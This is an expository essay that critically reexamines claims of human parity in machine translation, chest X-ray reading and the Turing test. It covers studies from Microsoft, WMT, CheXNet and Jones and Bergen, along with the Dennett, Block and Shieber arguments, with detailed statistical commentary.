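Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, measured the effect of context directly. Professional translators chose between the human and the Microsoft version, either for single sentences or for whole articles, all originally written in Chinese. Four of them compared accuracy against the Chinese, and another four judged only how well the English read:

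| Question and material | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Accuracy, whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

Judges comparing accuracy significantly preferred the human version when they saw whole articles, but had no significant preference when they saw single sentences. Leaving out ties, the human share rose from 45.5% for single sentences to 58.4% for whole articles. This rise is itself significant (p ≈ 0.01, if we treat the judgements as independent), which is better evidence that context matters than the first contrast alone, since one result can fall just short of significance and another just past it. On fluency, the judges preferred the human version even for single sentences. Microsoft's raters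 used a slider to score only meaning, so their ratings could easily miss this difference in fluency.

A bilingual co-author then looked for errors in 150 sentences without knowing who or what had translated them. The machine's version had at least one error in 118 sentences and the human version in 81. A second human translation, which another vendor had edited heavily for fluency, had errors in 103. When the professional judges read whole articles, they did not significantly prefer this second translation to the machine's for accuracy. Whether the machine matched "professional translators" therefore depended partly on which human translation it was compared with.

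### The WMT 2019 claims

In 2019 WMT switched to texts originally written in the source language and showed raters the sentences in their original order. Läubli and colleagues point out that a system that beat the human English-to-Czech translation in 2018 lost to the human translation in 2019. Under the new procedure, there were still three claims that a machine had equalled or surpassed people, all involving a system from Facebook.

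Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, checked claims that machine translation had matched or surpassed human translators. The raters were eight translators and six other people who knew both languages well. WMT's raters had seen the sentences in order, but only one at a time. Toral's raters saw the sentences before and after each one and could open the whole article.

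| Direction | Claim in 2019 | Translators who preferred human / machine | After the recheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | Better than human | 36.9% / 34.9% | Parity |
| English to Russian | Parity | 42.3% / 34.4% | Human better |
| German to English | Parity | 46% / 34% and 57% / 35% (two translators) | Human better |

Only the English-to-German claim remained, weakened from superiority to parity. It also rests on a null result. Excluding ties, the translators chose the human version in 222 of 432 cases, or 51.4%, with a 95% interval of about 47% to 56%. That rules out a large overall preference but not a modest one, and one translator favored the human versions while the other favored the machine's. Toral suspects that the translators might have preferred a better human translation to the machine's.

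The German-to-English results give some support to this suspicion. WMT had two human translations for this direction, and the translators significantly preferred one of them to the machine's version but not the other. The only rater for this direction who was not a translator preferred the machine's version to both. For English to Russian, however, both translators and other raters favoured the human version, so untrained raters do not always favour machines. Toral also leaves open whose opinion should count, given that most people who use machine translation are not translators.

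### What Microsoft had claimed

Hassan and colleagues wrote that parity on one test set holds only relative to particular human translations, might not extend to other languages or subjects, and does not mean a translation is free of errors. Their rating method was close to the one WMT used at the time. They also made the test harder for their system by ordering a new human translation, since the system would have beaten the conference's version by seven points. They published all their ratings, which made the reanalysis by Toral and colleagues possible.

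Their result on single sentences held up fairly well. Läubli and colleagues asked professional translators to judge the accuracy of isolated sentences and also found no significant preference, even though all the sentences came from the harder half of the test.

This defence works for a claim about accuracy ratings of isolated sentences. But the paper's title and abstract claim parity in translating news, which people read as whole articles. The caveats about other languages and subjects do not cover this difference, because the result changed for the same language pair and the same articles once the judges could read them whole.

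### LLMs against professional translators

LLMs can take in a whole article, which makes it easier to keep a festival's name consistent. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) compared LLMs with professional translators on material including news, social media posts, fiction and speech. All texts were originally in the source language, and judges saw several passages of a document together. For news, speech and social media, the organisers also selected difficult texts using a program that predicts how well a passage will translate.

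Human translations were available for 15 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or beat them in ten, and its lead was statistically significant in eight of those, so only two of the ten results could reflect a failure to detect a difference. From English to Russian, for example, it scored 83.4 out of 100 and the human translation scored 70.5. Human translations were still clearly better in some languages, such as Icelandic, where they scored 87.5 and Gemini scored 77.6. The models tested are from 2025, and current ones are probably better.

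Some of the ten results mean less than others. From English to Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, Gemini ranked first with 9.8 points and the human translation second with 9.6, but the judges considered both translations almost worthless. A single annotator did all the judging from Czech to German, where Gemini led by 90.7 to 82.8.

Because these tests used original source texts and longer context, two of the old objections can no longer explain the machines' success. The judges' expertise might still matter. Groups made up mainly of professional translators judged six of the 15 pairs, and the human translation came first or tied for first in five of them. In the other nine, where most judges were university staff, students or selected crowd workers, it did so only once. A split at least this uneven would arise by chance about one time in 90. But WMT did not assign judges to languages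 at random, so the split may have other causes. Different agencies produced the human translations, and models may be weaker in small languages such as Icelandic and Estonian, which both had professional judges.

A later experiment weakens the case for relying on expert judges. Professional judges at WMT had ranked the human translation from English to Japanese alone in first place, with 89.2 against Gemini's 85.8. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators judge 97 passages from the same test again, with clearer scoring guidelines. Gemini scored higher this time, by 80.4 to 75.5 when judges saw one translation at a time and by 82.5 to 81.1 when they saw four side by side. The new sample left out fiction, which may explain some of the reversal. Still, two groups of professionals disagreed about which translation was better, so using professional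 judges does not settle that question.

Kocmi and colleagues report that a researcher with translation experience re-examined 40 documents translated from English to Serbian. The researcher found that the official judges had overlooked some words that do not exist in Serbian and had marked some correct passages as wrong. Gemini still came out ahead of the human translation, although the human version had slightly more passages that the researcher marked as exceptionally idiomatic.

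The human translations used in these comparisons have become a weak point. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reviewed the WMT evaluations in which trained annotators marked each error. A human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. The exception in the earlier years was Chinese to English, the direction Microsoft had tested. The human translation for that pair came 12th of 16 in 2023, and annotators found errors in 87% of its passages. Such a result reflects the quality of the translation WMT bought as much as the quality of the machines. Kocmi and colleagues note that WMT's human translations do not necessarily go through the checks that a sworn translation or a published novel would.

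Counting errors is also a fairly narrow way to judge a translation. In the 2025 evaluation, fiction received the highest scores, which surprised the organisers. One reason may be that they had not selected the stories for difficulty. Another, they suggest, is that judges who look for errors may give high marks to a translation that makes no mistakes but loses the author's voice.

For the 2026 evaluation, WMT planned to have judges compare several translations at once and count failures to follow instructions, such as those on style or terminology, as errors. But WMT (2026) announced that any reference translations would be machine output that people had edited or that software had selected and reviewed. Comparing a model's translations with such references cannot show whether the model matches a professional who translates from scratch.

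## Reading chest X-rays and forecasting the end of radiology jobs

The transcription and translation studies claimed that a machine had matched people at a task. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI, went further and forecast the end of a profession. "People should stop training radiologists now," he told a conference in Toronto. According to The New Republic, he said it was "just completely obvious" that within five years deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, would do better than radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans. He then added that "it might be ten years", according to the podcast Data Skeptic. The ten years ended in the autumn of 2026.

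The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, splits this statement into a prediction and a prescription. The prediction, that AI will take over reading scans, was within Hinton's expertise. The prescription, to stop training radiologists, also depends on what else radiologists do, who is liable for mistakes and how many scans patients need.

### What CheXNet measured

An image classifier of that period output a probability for each label in its training data, such as 0.85 for "pneumonia". Researchers chose a cut-off to turn each probability into a yes or no.

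A year after the forecast, *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) announced a classifier that detected pneumonia "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists". The images came from a public collection of 112,120 frontal chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Software had extracted up to 14 disease labels per image from radiology reports. The classifier learned from 98,637 of these images, shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels. The test used 420 images from other patients. Four Stanford radiologists with 4 to 28 years of experience labelled the same 420 images without any information about the patients.

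The comparison used no independent evidence of who really had pneumonia. Instead, Rajpurkar and colleagues treated the four radiologists and CheXNet as five readers, scored each against the other four in turn and averaged the results. Their score, F1, combines precision (the share of a reader's pneumonia labels that the other reader shares) with recall (the share of the other reader's pneumonia labels that this reader also gives):

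F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If two readers each flag 100 images, an F1 of 0.39 means that 39 of those images are the same.

CheXNet scored 0.435, with a 95% interval of 0.387 to 0.481. The four radiologists averaged 0.387, with an interval of 0.330 to 0.442. The interval for the difference ran from 0.005 to 0.084, so it just excluded zero. One of the radiologists scored 0.442, higher than CheXNet.

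Rajpurkar and colleagues calculated these intervals by resampling the images, so the intervals don't account for differences between radiologists. The four individual scores suggest a 95% interval of roughly 0.33 to 0.45 for the average radiologist, which includes CheXNet's score. This interval is only approximate because each radiologist's score depends partly on the others' labels. But four radiologists are too few to show that a machine beats radiologists in general, just as three transcribers were too few to settle the question on Switchboard.

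The score also measures agreement rather than correctness, so a radiologist who spotted real cases that everyone else overlooked would lose points. Going by the published averages, two radiologists agreed with each other at an F1 of only about 0.37, so CheXNet agreed with radiologists somewhat better than they agreed among themselves. That is a respectable result for a model that takes in a small image and outputs a single number, but it doesn't show that CheXNet was better at finding pneumonia.

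Rajpurkar and colleagues acknowledge that the test conditions limited the radiologists. Up to 15% of accurate diagnoses need a view from the side, and radiologists read chest X-rays less well without the patient's history. Neither the radiologists nor CheXNet had these, but CheXNet could not have used them. Microsoft's transcribers were similarly limited to the clips given to the machine.

### From one label to a complete reading

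For Hinton's prediction to come true, a model would have to work on other hospitals' images, notice findings outside its list of labels, and take earlier scans and the patient's history into account. His advice also required that reading make up most of a radiologist's work, that someone accept liability for the machine's errors, and that the number of scans not grow much as reading got cheaper.

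CheXNet's training and test images came from the same collection, so its test results are weak evidence of how it would perform at other hospitals. Later models have done well on harder tests that use scans from elsewhere. *Pillar-0* (2025) presents a model for CT and MRI scans and measures it by AUROC, the chance that it gives a random scan with a finding a higher score than a random scan without it. The average was 86.4% on abdominal and pelvic CT scans from the developers' own test set and 82.2% on scans from Stanford. Some of the drop may come from a different mix of findings. On the Stanford scans, the model still did better than one developed on Stanford's own data, which scored 80.6%.

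Narrow coverage was a bigger obstacle. Deena Mousa, in an essay that Gans quotes, explains that most radiology models detect one finding in one type of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. Newer models are much broader. *Pillar-0* covers 366 tasks, and its model did better than its rivals on 319 of them. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Hollon, 2026) describes Neuro-VL, which learned from nearly a million neuroimaging studies and can interpret a complete examination, write the report and compare a scan with earlier ones. It was also harder to mislead with false clinical assumptions than leading models from OpenAI and Google. These comparisons are between models, so they show that AI is acquiring abilities CheXNet lacked, but not that it performs them as well as a radiologist.

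General-purpose models have improved quickly on hard cases. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) collected 50 difficult scans and asked for one diagnosis each, with no explanation or expression of doubt. Four board-certified radiologists scored 83%, four trainees 45% and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, 30%. Two months later, in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), the same group reported that Google's new model scored 51% through its web interface and averaged 57% over three runs at a high reasoning setting.

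In the second version of the test, which had 200 cases and 16 models, readers also rated their confidence and could answer "I don't know". A confident correct diagnosis earned full points, a confident wrong one lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the strongest models came close to the radiologists in the share of correct diagnoses. But the radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

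In an invented example, two readers each diagnose 120 of the 200 cases correctly. One is fully confident every time, so it gains ten points for each correct answer, loses ten for each wrong one, and ends with 400. The other says "I don't know" in the 80 cases it can't solve, so it loses nothing and ends with 1,200. Their accuracy is the same, but a hospital could leave many more cases to the second reader because it hands over the ones it would get wrong.

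Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, report much lower scores. They gave seven AI systems 32 real cases, mostly orthopaedic, each with a feature that experts expected to mislead a model. The best systems passed eight. All seven failed the same eleven, and all missed a hidden second fracture on one hip X-ray. Many of the cases also asked for a treatment plan, so a system could read the image correctly and still fail. Sharma and colleagues consider the material suitable for a surgical trainee, but they report pass rates only for models.

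Six of the *ClinEdge* scenarios had both a multiple-choice and an open-ended version, with the same patient and images. Seven systems answered each version once, and in 16 of the 42 comparisons, a system passed one version and failed the other. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs, but that is unlikely to explain the most extreme case, a scenario about the neck, where all seven systems passed the open-ended version and only one passed the multiple-choice version.

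### From reading scans to doing the job

Radiologists spend only about a third of their time on diagnosis, according to Mousa. They spend the rest supervising examinations, discussing results with other doctors, teaching, and checking which scans doctors have ordered. Some also perform procedures on patients.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If AI took over all the reading and nothing else changed, the same number of scans would need two-thirds as many radiologists. If reading takes up a share r of the time and AI does a share a of the reading, hospitals need as many radiologists as before once the number of scans grows by

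1 / (1 − r × a) − 1

assuming that the other work grows in step. With r at one third, that is 50% if AI does all the reading and 20% if it does half. Losing a third of all posts would be a severe blow to the profession, but hospitals would still have to replace the radiologists who retire. So even complete success at the task would not by itself have justified an end to training.

Payment rules and liability also keep doctors involved. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (2026). It is unclear how anyone could hold an AI responsible for a missed diagnosis. Mousa adds that insurers hesitate to cover automated diagnosis because one flaw could harm many patients, and that a developer who retrains an approved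 model needs new approval. Better models would not automatically remove these obstacles, but governments and insurers could.

Demand for scans has kept growing. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, from a company that sells radiology AI, cites Royal College of Radiologists figures showing that imaging demand rose by 8% in 2024 and the radiologist workforce by 4.7%. Cheaper reading may have contributed to the rise in demand, but these figures can't show whether it did. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that in the United States, an ageing population and wider health insurance have raised demand for medical care in general.

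The number of active US radiologists grew by about 10% in the decade after the forecast, according to an economist Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In May 2026, 7,469 job postings were open, 1,470 of them for more than 60 days. At the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, the radiology staff in Rochester, Minnesota, had grown by 55% since 2016 to 400, Radiology Business reported in *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. US programmes also offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4% more than the year before.

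Radiologists have become heavy users of AI. In early 2026, about three-quarters of some 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices were for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes systems that measure tumours, flag abnormalities and move urgent scans up the queue, and some that draft an interpretation. *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (The Star, 2025) reports that one Mayo Clinic radiologist helped develop a tool that saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image.

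Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist and co-author of *CheXNet*, told Smithsonian Magazine that even an AI that is more reliable on average will make some mistakes that people would not. Someone has to catch those mistakes, and Wu argues that doctors can't safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong. This is a reason to keep training radiologists even after AI becomes more accurate than they are on average, although it becomes a weaker reason as the machine's errors become rarer.

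### Hinton's later account

In May 2025 Hinton said he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. This defends his prediction but not his advice, which makes sense only if image analysis is most of the job.

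He conceded more in June 2026, calling his forecast "a bad prediction" in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). One reason he gave was that health care is "elastic", meaning that doctors order more scans when scans become cheaper to read. He also said he had not known enough about what radiologists do. WCBM's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (2026) quotes him describing his model for the profession, a former student who "didn't particularly like people" and spent his working life interpreting scans.

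Hinton's forecast about AI's ability was too early, but it looks more accurate after ten years than it did after five. By 2026 AI could match or beat doctors at some specific readings, and the best general models diagnosed nearly as many hard cases correctly as radiologists did, though the models made more confident mistakes. His forecast about jobs was wrong about the direction as well as the timing. Employment figures are a poor guide to what AI can do, since the models' scores on hard scans rose sharply between 2025 and 2026 while hospitals were still struggling to fill radiology posts.

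Gans compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine and argues that their survival should make us more confident that AI won't displace people in other jobs. One profession is weak evidence for that, especially when demand for its work is growing and the law requires a doctor's final reading. For most of the decade, the tools radiologists faced also looked for only one finding at a time. Models that can interpret a complete examination and write the report are recent, so we can learn little about their effect from employment figures up to 2026.

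## Five minutes of typed conversation

A transcript, translation or X-ray label shows how well a system does one task, but a typed conversation can turn to any subject, so many people have treated it as a test of general intelligence. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed such a test in 1950. He dismissed the question "Can machines think?" as "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. *The Turing Test* (Proudfoot, 2024), an encyclopedia entry, gives the basic rules. A human interrogator exchanges text with a person and with a computer that pretends to be human, and tries to identify the computer.

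Turing first described the game with only human players. A man pretends to be a woman, a woman tries to help the interrogator, and the interrogator has to decide which is which. Turing then replaced the man with a computer and asked whether interrogators would decide wrongly as often as before.

Turing chose typed text so that voice, handwriting and looks would not reveal which participant was the machine. He wanted to test intellectual abilities separately from physical ones, and saw no reason to penalise a machine for doing badly in a beauty contest. This deliberately narrows the output channel, but the interrogator can still ask anything that can be put into words. In Turing's sample dialogue, the interrogator asks for a sonnet, a chess move and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The answer to the sum comes after about 30 seconds and is wrong by 100. Turing explained that a machine would have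 to make such mistakes deliberately, since perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. Five minutes has since become the usual length of the test. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) point out that Turing was making a forecast and set neither a time limit nor a pass mark of 70%.

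### Three experiments with language models

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026; first version released in 2025) reports an experiment with 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. Half the conversations had eight messages or fewer. The machines were three LLMs and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

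A minimal prompt told the LLM to convince the interrogator that it was human, and supplied background such as recent news. A longer "persona" prompt also told it to write like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had chosen this persona, along with GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, after trying out five prompts and seven models. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human:

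| System | Undergraduates | Online workers | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Most headlines were about judges picking GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, a figure that comes from 254 games and has a 95% interval of 67% to 78%. The imitation is striking, but it doesn't make GPT-4.5 indistinguishable from the people it played against. Judges who couldn't tell them apart would have picked each about half the time. These judges noticed a difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it. Anyone who knew this could reverse every verdict and identify GPT-4.5 correctly 73% of the time. The judges couldn't learn to do this during the experiment because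 nobody told them after each game whether they had been right.

Jones and Bergen reply that if two people competed, one might also seem more human than the other because of personality or manner, so a machine that beats most people may still lie within the human range. That is a reasonable defence of the word "pass", but it also means that the test measures how well a player fits the judge's idea of a human, which many people don't fit especially well. Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude.

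LLaMa's 56%, which looks more like a tie, averages two different results. Online workers picked LLaMa as the human in 65% of games and undergraduates in 45%, a gap unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.002). The undergraduates may have used local knowledge, such as slang or lunch spots on campus. The interval for their result, 36% to 55%, is consistent with either guessing or a real ability to spot the machine. Jones and Bergen counted the result as a pass because it was not significantly below 50%. Like Microsoft's definition of parity in translation, this rule makes a pass easier with less data. ELIZA provides a partial safeguard because judges caught it in 77% of games, which shows they could detect at least a large difference.

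GPT-4o's low rate probably has more to do with its prompt than with the model. In an earlier two-player version, judges talked to one partner at a time and took GPT-4o for human 77% of the time when it had a persona. GPT-4.5 did not score significantly higher than ELIZA in either group when it had only the minimal prompt.

Jones and Bergen later repeated the experiment with 205 online workers and games of exactly 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5, which judges picked as the human in 59% of games. That is above half, but the difference is only just statistically significant. LLaMa got 56%, down from 65% among online workers in the shorter games, though a drop of that size could easily be chance. Longer games may have helped the judges a little, but the judges still could not reliably find the human.

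Temtsin and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. They put players in separate rooms at a New Zealand university, set no time limit, and used GPT-4-Turbo. Judges identified the model in 36 of 37 games, which took 14 minutes on average. Following Turing's original wording, the researchers also had men imitate women, and the men fooled the judges in 21 of 37 games.

Temtsin and colleagues suspect that short time limits explain the earlier passes. Their data offer little support for this, since judges were not significantly more or less accurate in longer games. Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games were also slightly longer than the average game in New Zealand. The prompt seems a more likely cause of the difference in results. It required GPT-4-Turbo to answer "in formal language" but also to make frequent grammatical errors, which is an odd way for a student to chat. GPT-4-Turbo was also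 an older model than GPT-4.5. Nobody has varied the prompt, the model and the time limit separately, so we can't tell from these two studies how much each contributed.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do badly in Finnish, because it would have been trained on less Finnish than English and because spoken Finnish differs markedly from written Finnish. In May 2026 they ran 36 games with ChatGPT 5.2. The games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Judges were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three.

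Segersven and Henttonen called this a pass because the result did not differ significantly from chance. If we count an undecided game as half right, the judges' accuracy was 51%, with a 95% interval of about 35% to 68%. The data therefore fit a true accuracy of one in three about as well as two in three. An equivalence test would succeed only if we treated any accuracy within about 15 percentage points of 50% as equivalent to chance.

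The judges' reasons are more informative than the final count. In 23 rounds, a judge cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. Two of those verdicts were correct, 15 were wrong and six were undecided. Judges who looked for personal memories, tastes and feelings were right somewhat more often than wrong. Part of the model's success thus came from judges' outdated belief that LLMs can't write colloquial Finnish.

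### Conversation as a quick probe

Turing's supporters have a good argument that a short conversation can show more than conversational skill. In *Can Machines Think?*, first published in 1985, the philosopher Dennett (2004) argued that nothing could win the imitation game without being able to do many other intelligent things. For example, a judge might type "The committee denied the group a parade permit because they advocated violence" and ask who "they" are. If "advocated" is changed to "feared", the answer changes from the group to the committee. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so a player has to know something about committees, parades and why officials refuse permits. The judge can then ask about any other subject, which would require similar knowledge.

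Dennett compares this to a quick test for great cities. A city passes if, on a random day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a certain elaborate French fish dish for lunch. None of these makes a city great, but a city that has all of them will normally have much else, so the visitor doesn't have to inspect everything. In the same way, a few well-chosen questions sample a much larger body of knowledge and skill.

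The inference depends on the judge's freedom to ask about anything. Dennett tried out CYRUS, a program that answered questions as if it were Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State. It could handle thousands of questions about Vance's travels and meetings, but when Dennett asked whether it had ever met a female head of state, it couldn't answer yes or no. Someone who read only a transcript of its good answers would have greatly overestimated its knowledge.

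Restricting the topic can help a program pass as human. At the first Loebner Prize contest, held in Boston in 1991, the organisers limited each contestant to one subject. The winning program's subject was "whimsical conversation", in which a reply that makes no sense can pass for a joke, and half of the ten judges took the program for a person. Three judges took a human Shakespeare enthusiast for a computer, one because she knew too much. Later contests dropped the restriction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, fairly simple questions easily exposed all the entrants of the 1990s. Epstein, who had organised the first contest, wrote in *Parsing the Turing Test* (2008) that by some measures conversational programs had made little progress since ELIZA.

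Today's judges can ask about anything, as Dennett wanted, but they seldom use that freedom as he imagined, and their conversations test a model's manner far more than its understanding. Jones and Bergen found small talk in 61% of games and questions about knowledge or reasoning in 12%. Judges mostly explained their verdicts by citing writing style or how the conversation flowed. Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective strategies, probably because training data contain so much about both.

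Dennett thought it unlikely that any computer would ever pass the Turing test, because he had a much harder interrogation in mind. The recent passes neither refute nor confirm his argument, since the judges rarely asked the questions it depends on.

Testing for wide knowledge is also now a poor way to identify the human. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a UC San Diego press release about the study, Bergen says that AI can now answer many questions faster and more accurately than people. Judges who picked a player because it didn't know something were among the most accurate. An LLM that shows everything it can do will fail Turing's test, so failing is no longer good evidence that a model lacks ability. Researchers can measure knowledge or reasoning by asking hard questions and marking the answers.

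### A machine that looks up its replies

The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that a machine could pass a long and demanding interrogation and still have no intelligence at all. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything a judge could type at any point in an hour's conversation. Programmers have written the replies beforehand by working out what a particular person, Aunt Bertha, would say. The machine looks up the conversation so far in its table and prints the stored reply.

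The machine would talk as well as Aunt Bertha, but in Block's words it "has the intelligence of a toaster". It would only pass on other people's thinking. Block concluded that behaviour alone can't establish intelligence, because how a machine produces the behaviour also matters.

Shieber accepts that a machine that converses using a table is logically possible, but argues that a judge can rule it out in practice. The judge has to establish that the machine being tested can converse sensibly in general, and that it can't be using a table.

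For general ability, the judge samples k random conversations, as described earlier, and requires sensible replies in at least three quarters of them. Now suppose the machine would in fact fail in half of all possible conversations. The judge should then see about k/2 failures, so a machine that passes has failed at most half as often as expected. A standard result in probability, the Chernoff bound, limits how often that can happen by luck. If μ is the expected number of failures, the chance of seeing a number smaller by a fraction δ or more is at most

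e^(−μδ²/2)

With μ = k/2 and δ = ½, this gives the bound e^(−k/16) from the discussion of narrow inputs. A machine that would fail more often is less likely to pass.

Shieber's figures for 100 and 1,000 conversations are correct, but his figure for 300 is wrong. In both the 2007 essay and the shorter *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (Shieber, 2006), he puts the chance of a wrong pass at about 1 in 10¹⁰ and concludes that testing all of humanity should produce none. The formula gives e^(−18.75), or about 1 in 140 million. At that rate, testing eight billion incompetent players could produce nearly 60 wrong passes. The judge would need 369 conversations to reach 1 in 10¹⁰.

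The slip doesn't weaken the argument, because the Chernoff bound overestimates the chance of passing. A direct calculation shows that a machine that handles exactly half of all conversations would pass a test of 300 conversations less than once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

To rule out a lookup table, Shieber compares its size with the storage available. English carries about one bit of information per character, so a judge could type roughly 2ⁿ different things in n characters, and the table needs at least one bit for each. Covering only half of them would halve the storage needed, but one more character from the judge would double it again.

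For the storage, he imagines filling the universe with bits. Physics suggests that nothing can store information in a space narrower than about 10⁻³⁵ metres, which allows 10¹⁰⁵ bits per cubic metre. The region of the universe that could affect us has a volume of less than 10⁷⁹ cubic metres. That makes at most 10¹⁸⁴ bits, and Shieber rounds the number up to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe. The table outgrows the universe when

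2ⁿ > 10²⁰⁰, so n > 200 × log₂10 ≈ 664

At five characters a word, 664 characters are about 133 words. Shieber rounds this to 670 characters and 140 words, less than a minute of speech.

The length of conversation the judge needs barely depends on the physics, because each extra character doubles the size of the table. Under a newer theory, a region's surface area limits the information it can hold, and the universe's capacity is about 10¹²⁰ bits, which would cut the conversation to 80 words. If the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the judge would still need only 800 words. The surface limit would also apply to a space the size of a head, where Block had suggested that infinitely divisible matter might store an unlimited amount of information.

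LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits at 16 bits each. By the same calculation, that is too little space for a complete table even for questions of nine words, so LLMs do not converse the way Block's machine does.

The weaker part of Shieber's argument is his assumption that judges draw at random from all possible conversations. People who open with small talk keep repeating the same few, so a program with stored answers to common questions and some evasions for the rest might last for several exchanges. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, a typical judge sent each player about four messages. If these averaged ten words, the judge typed about 40 words, well short of 133. Shieber does note that real judges can choose each question based on earlier answers, which could expose a weak program much faster than random questions would.

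Shieber claims only to have answered Block, and says that another argument against the test may succeed. A machine without a lookup table can still rely on shortcuts that work in conversation. Sensible replies in one-minute chats do not show that it can remember an agreement for a month, carry out a plan or repair a bicycle. Passing does not reliably indicate sensible replies either when judges choose the player that seems more human, since ELIZA sometimes won by being rude.

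A judge also has to make sure that the machine produces its own replies. Block describes a chess player who knows little chess but plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. In the same way, a program could secretly forward the judge's questions to a person and pass off the answers as its own.

### Systems built to pass

Passing the Turing test is weaker evidence of general ability if the developers built the system to pass. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim for it. A program built only to pass might have learned to chat and nothing else. If a program written to schedule trains could converse well for an hour, that would be strong evidence of general ability, because nobody had designed it to chat.

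Dennett saw the same danger in his test for great cities. A small town could pass by hiring some musicians, a few athletes and a cook who knows the one required dish, and renting a cheap Rembrandt, even though a visitor would find little there beyond the items on the list.

In 2014, organisers announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Its developers had made it pose as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that this persona made judges more tolerant of its limited conversation. They see a similar effect in later prompts that tell a model to be young, sassy and bad at maths.

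The objection applies only partly to LLMs. Nobody trains them specifically for Turing's game, but they first learn to predict text written mostly by people, which is close to what the game rewards. Developers then train them to be helpful assistants, which makes them sound less like a stranger in a chat window. The persona prompt reverses some of this, and it raised GPT-4.5's rate from 36% to 73%. Jones and Bergen had picked that prompt because it did well in earlier trials of the same game. The 73% comes from new games, so it is a fair estimate for that model with that prompt, but the researchers had adapted the system to the test.

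Jones and Bergen don't think the prompt undermines the result. Every machine needs instructions, they argue, and simple tricks alone can't explain a win, because the machine has to seem more human than the real person it competes against. Their first point is fair, but they underestimate how much a trick can help when the human opponent isn't using it. Many judges decide by style, and the people in the experiment weren't told to play an introverted teenager who uses slang. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 with the same instructions. The Finnish judges' mistakes about colloquial language show how style can count against a real person.

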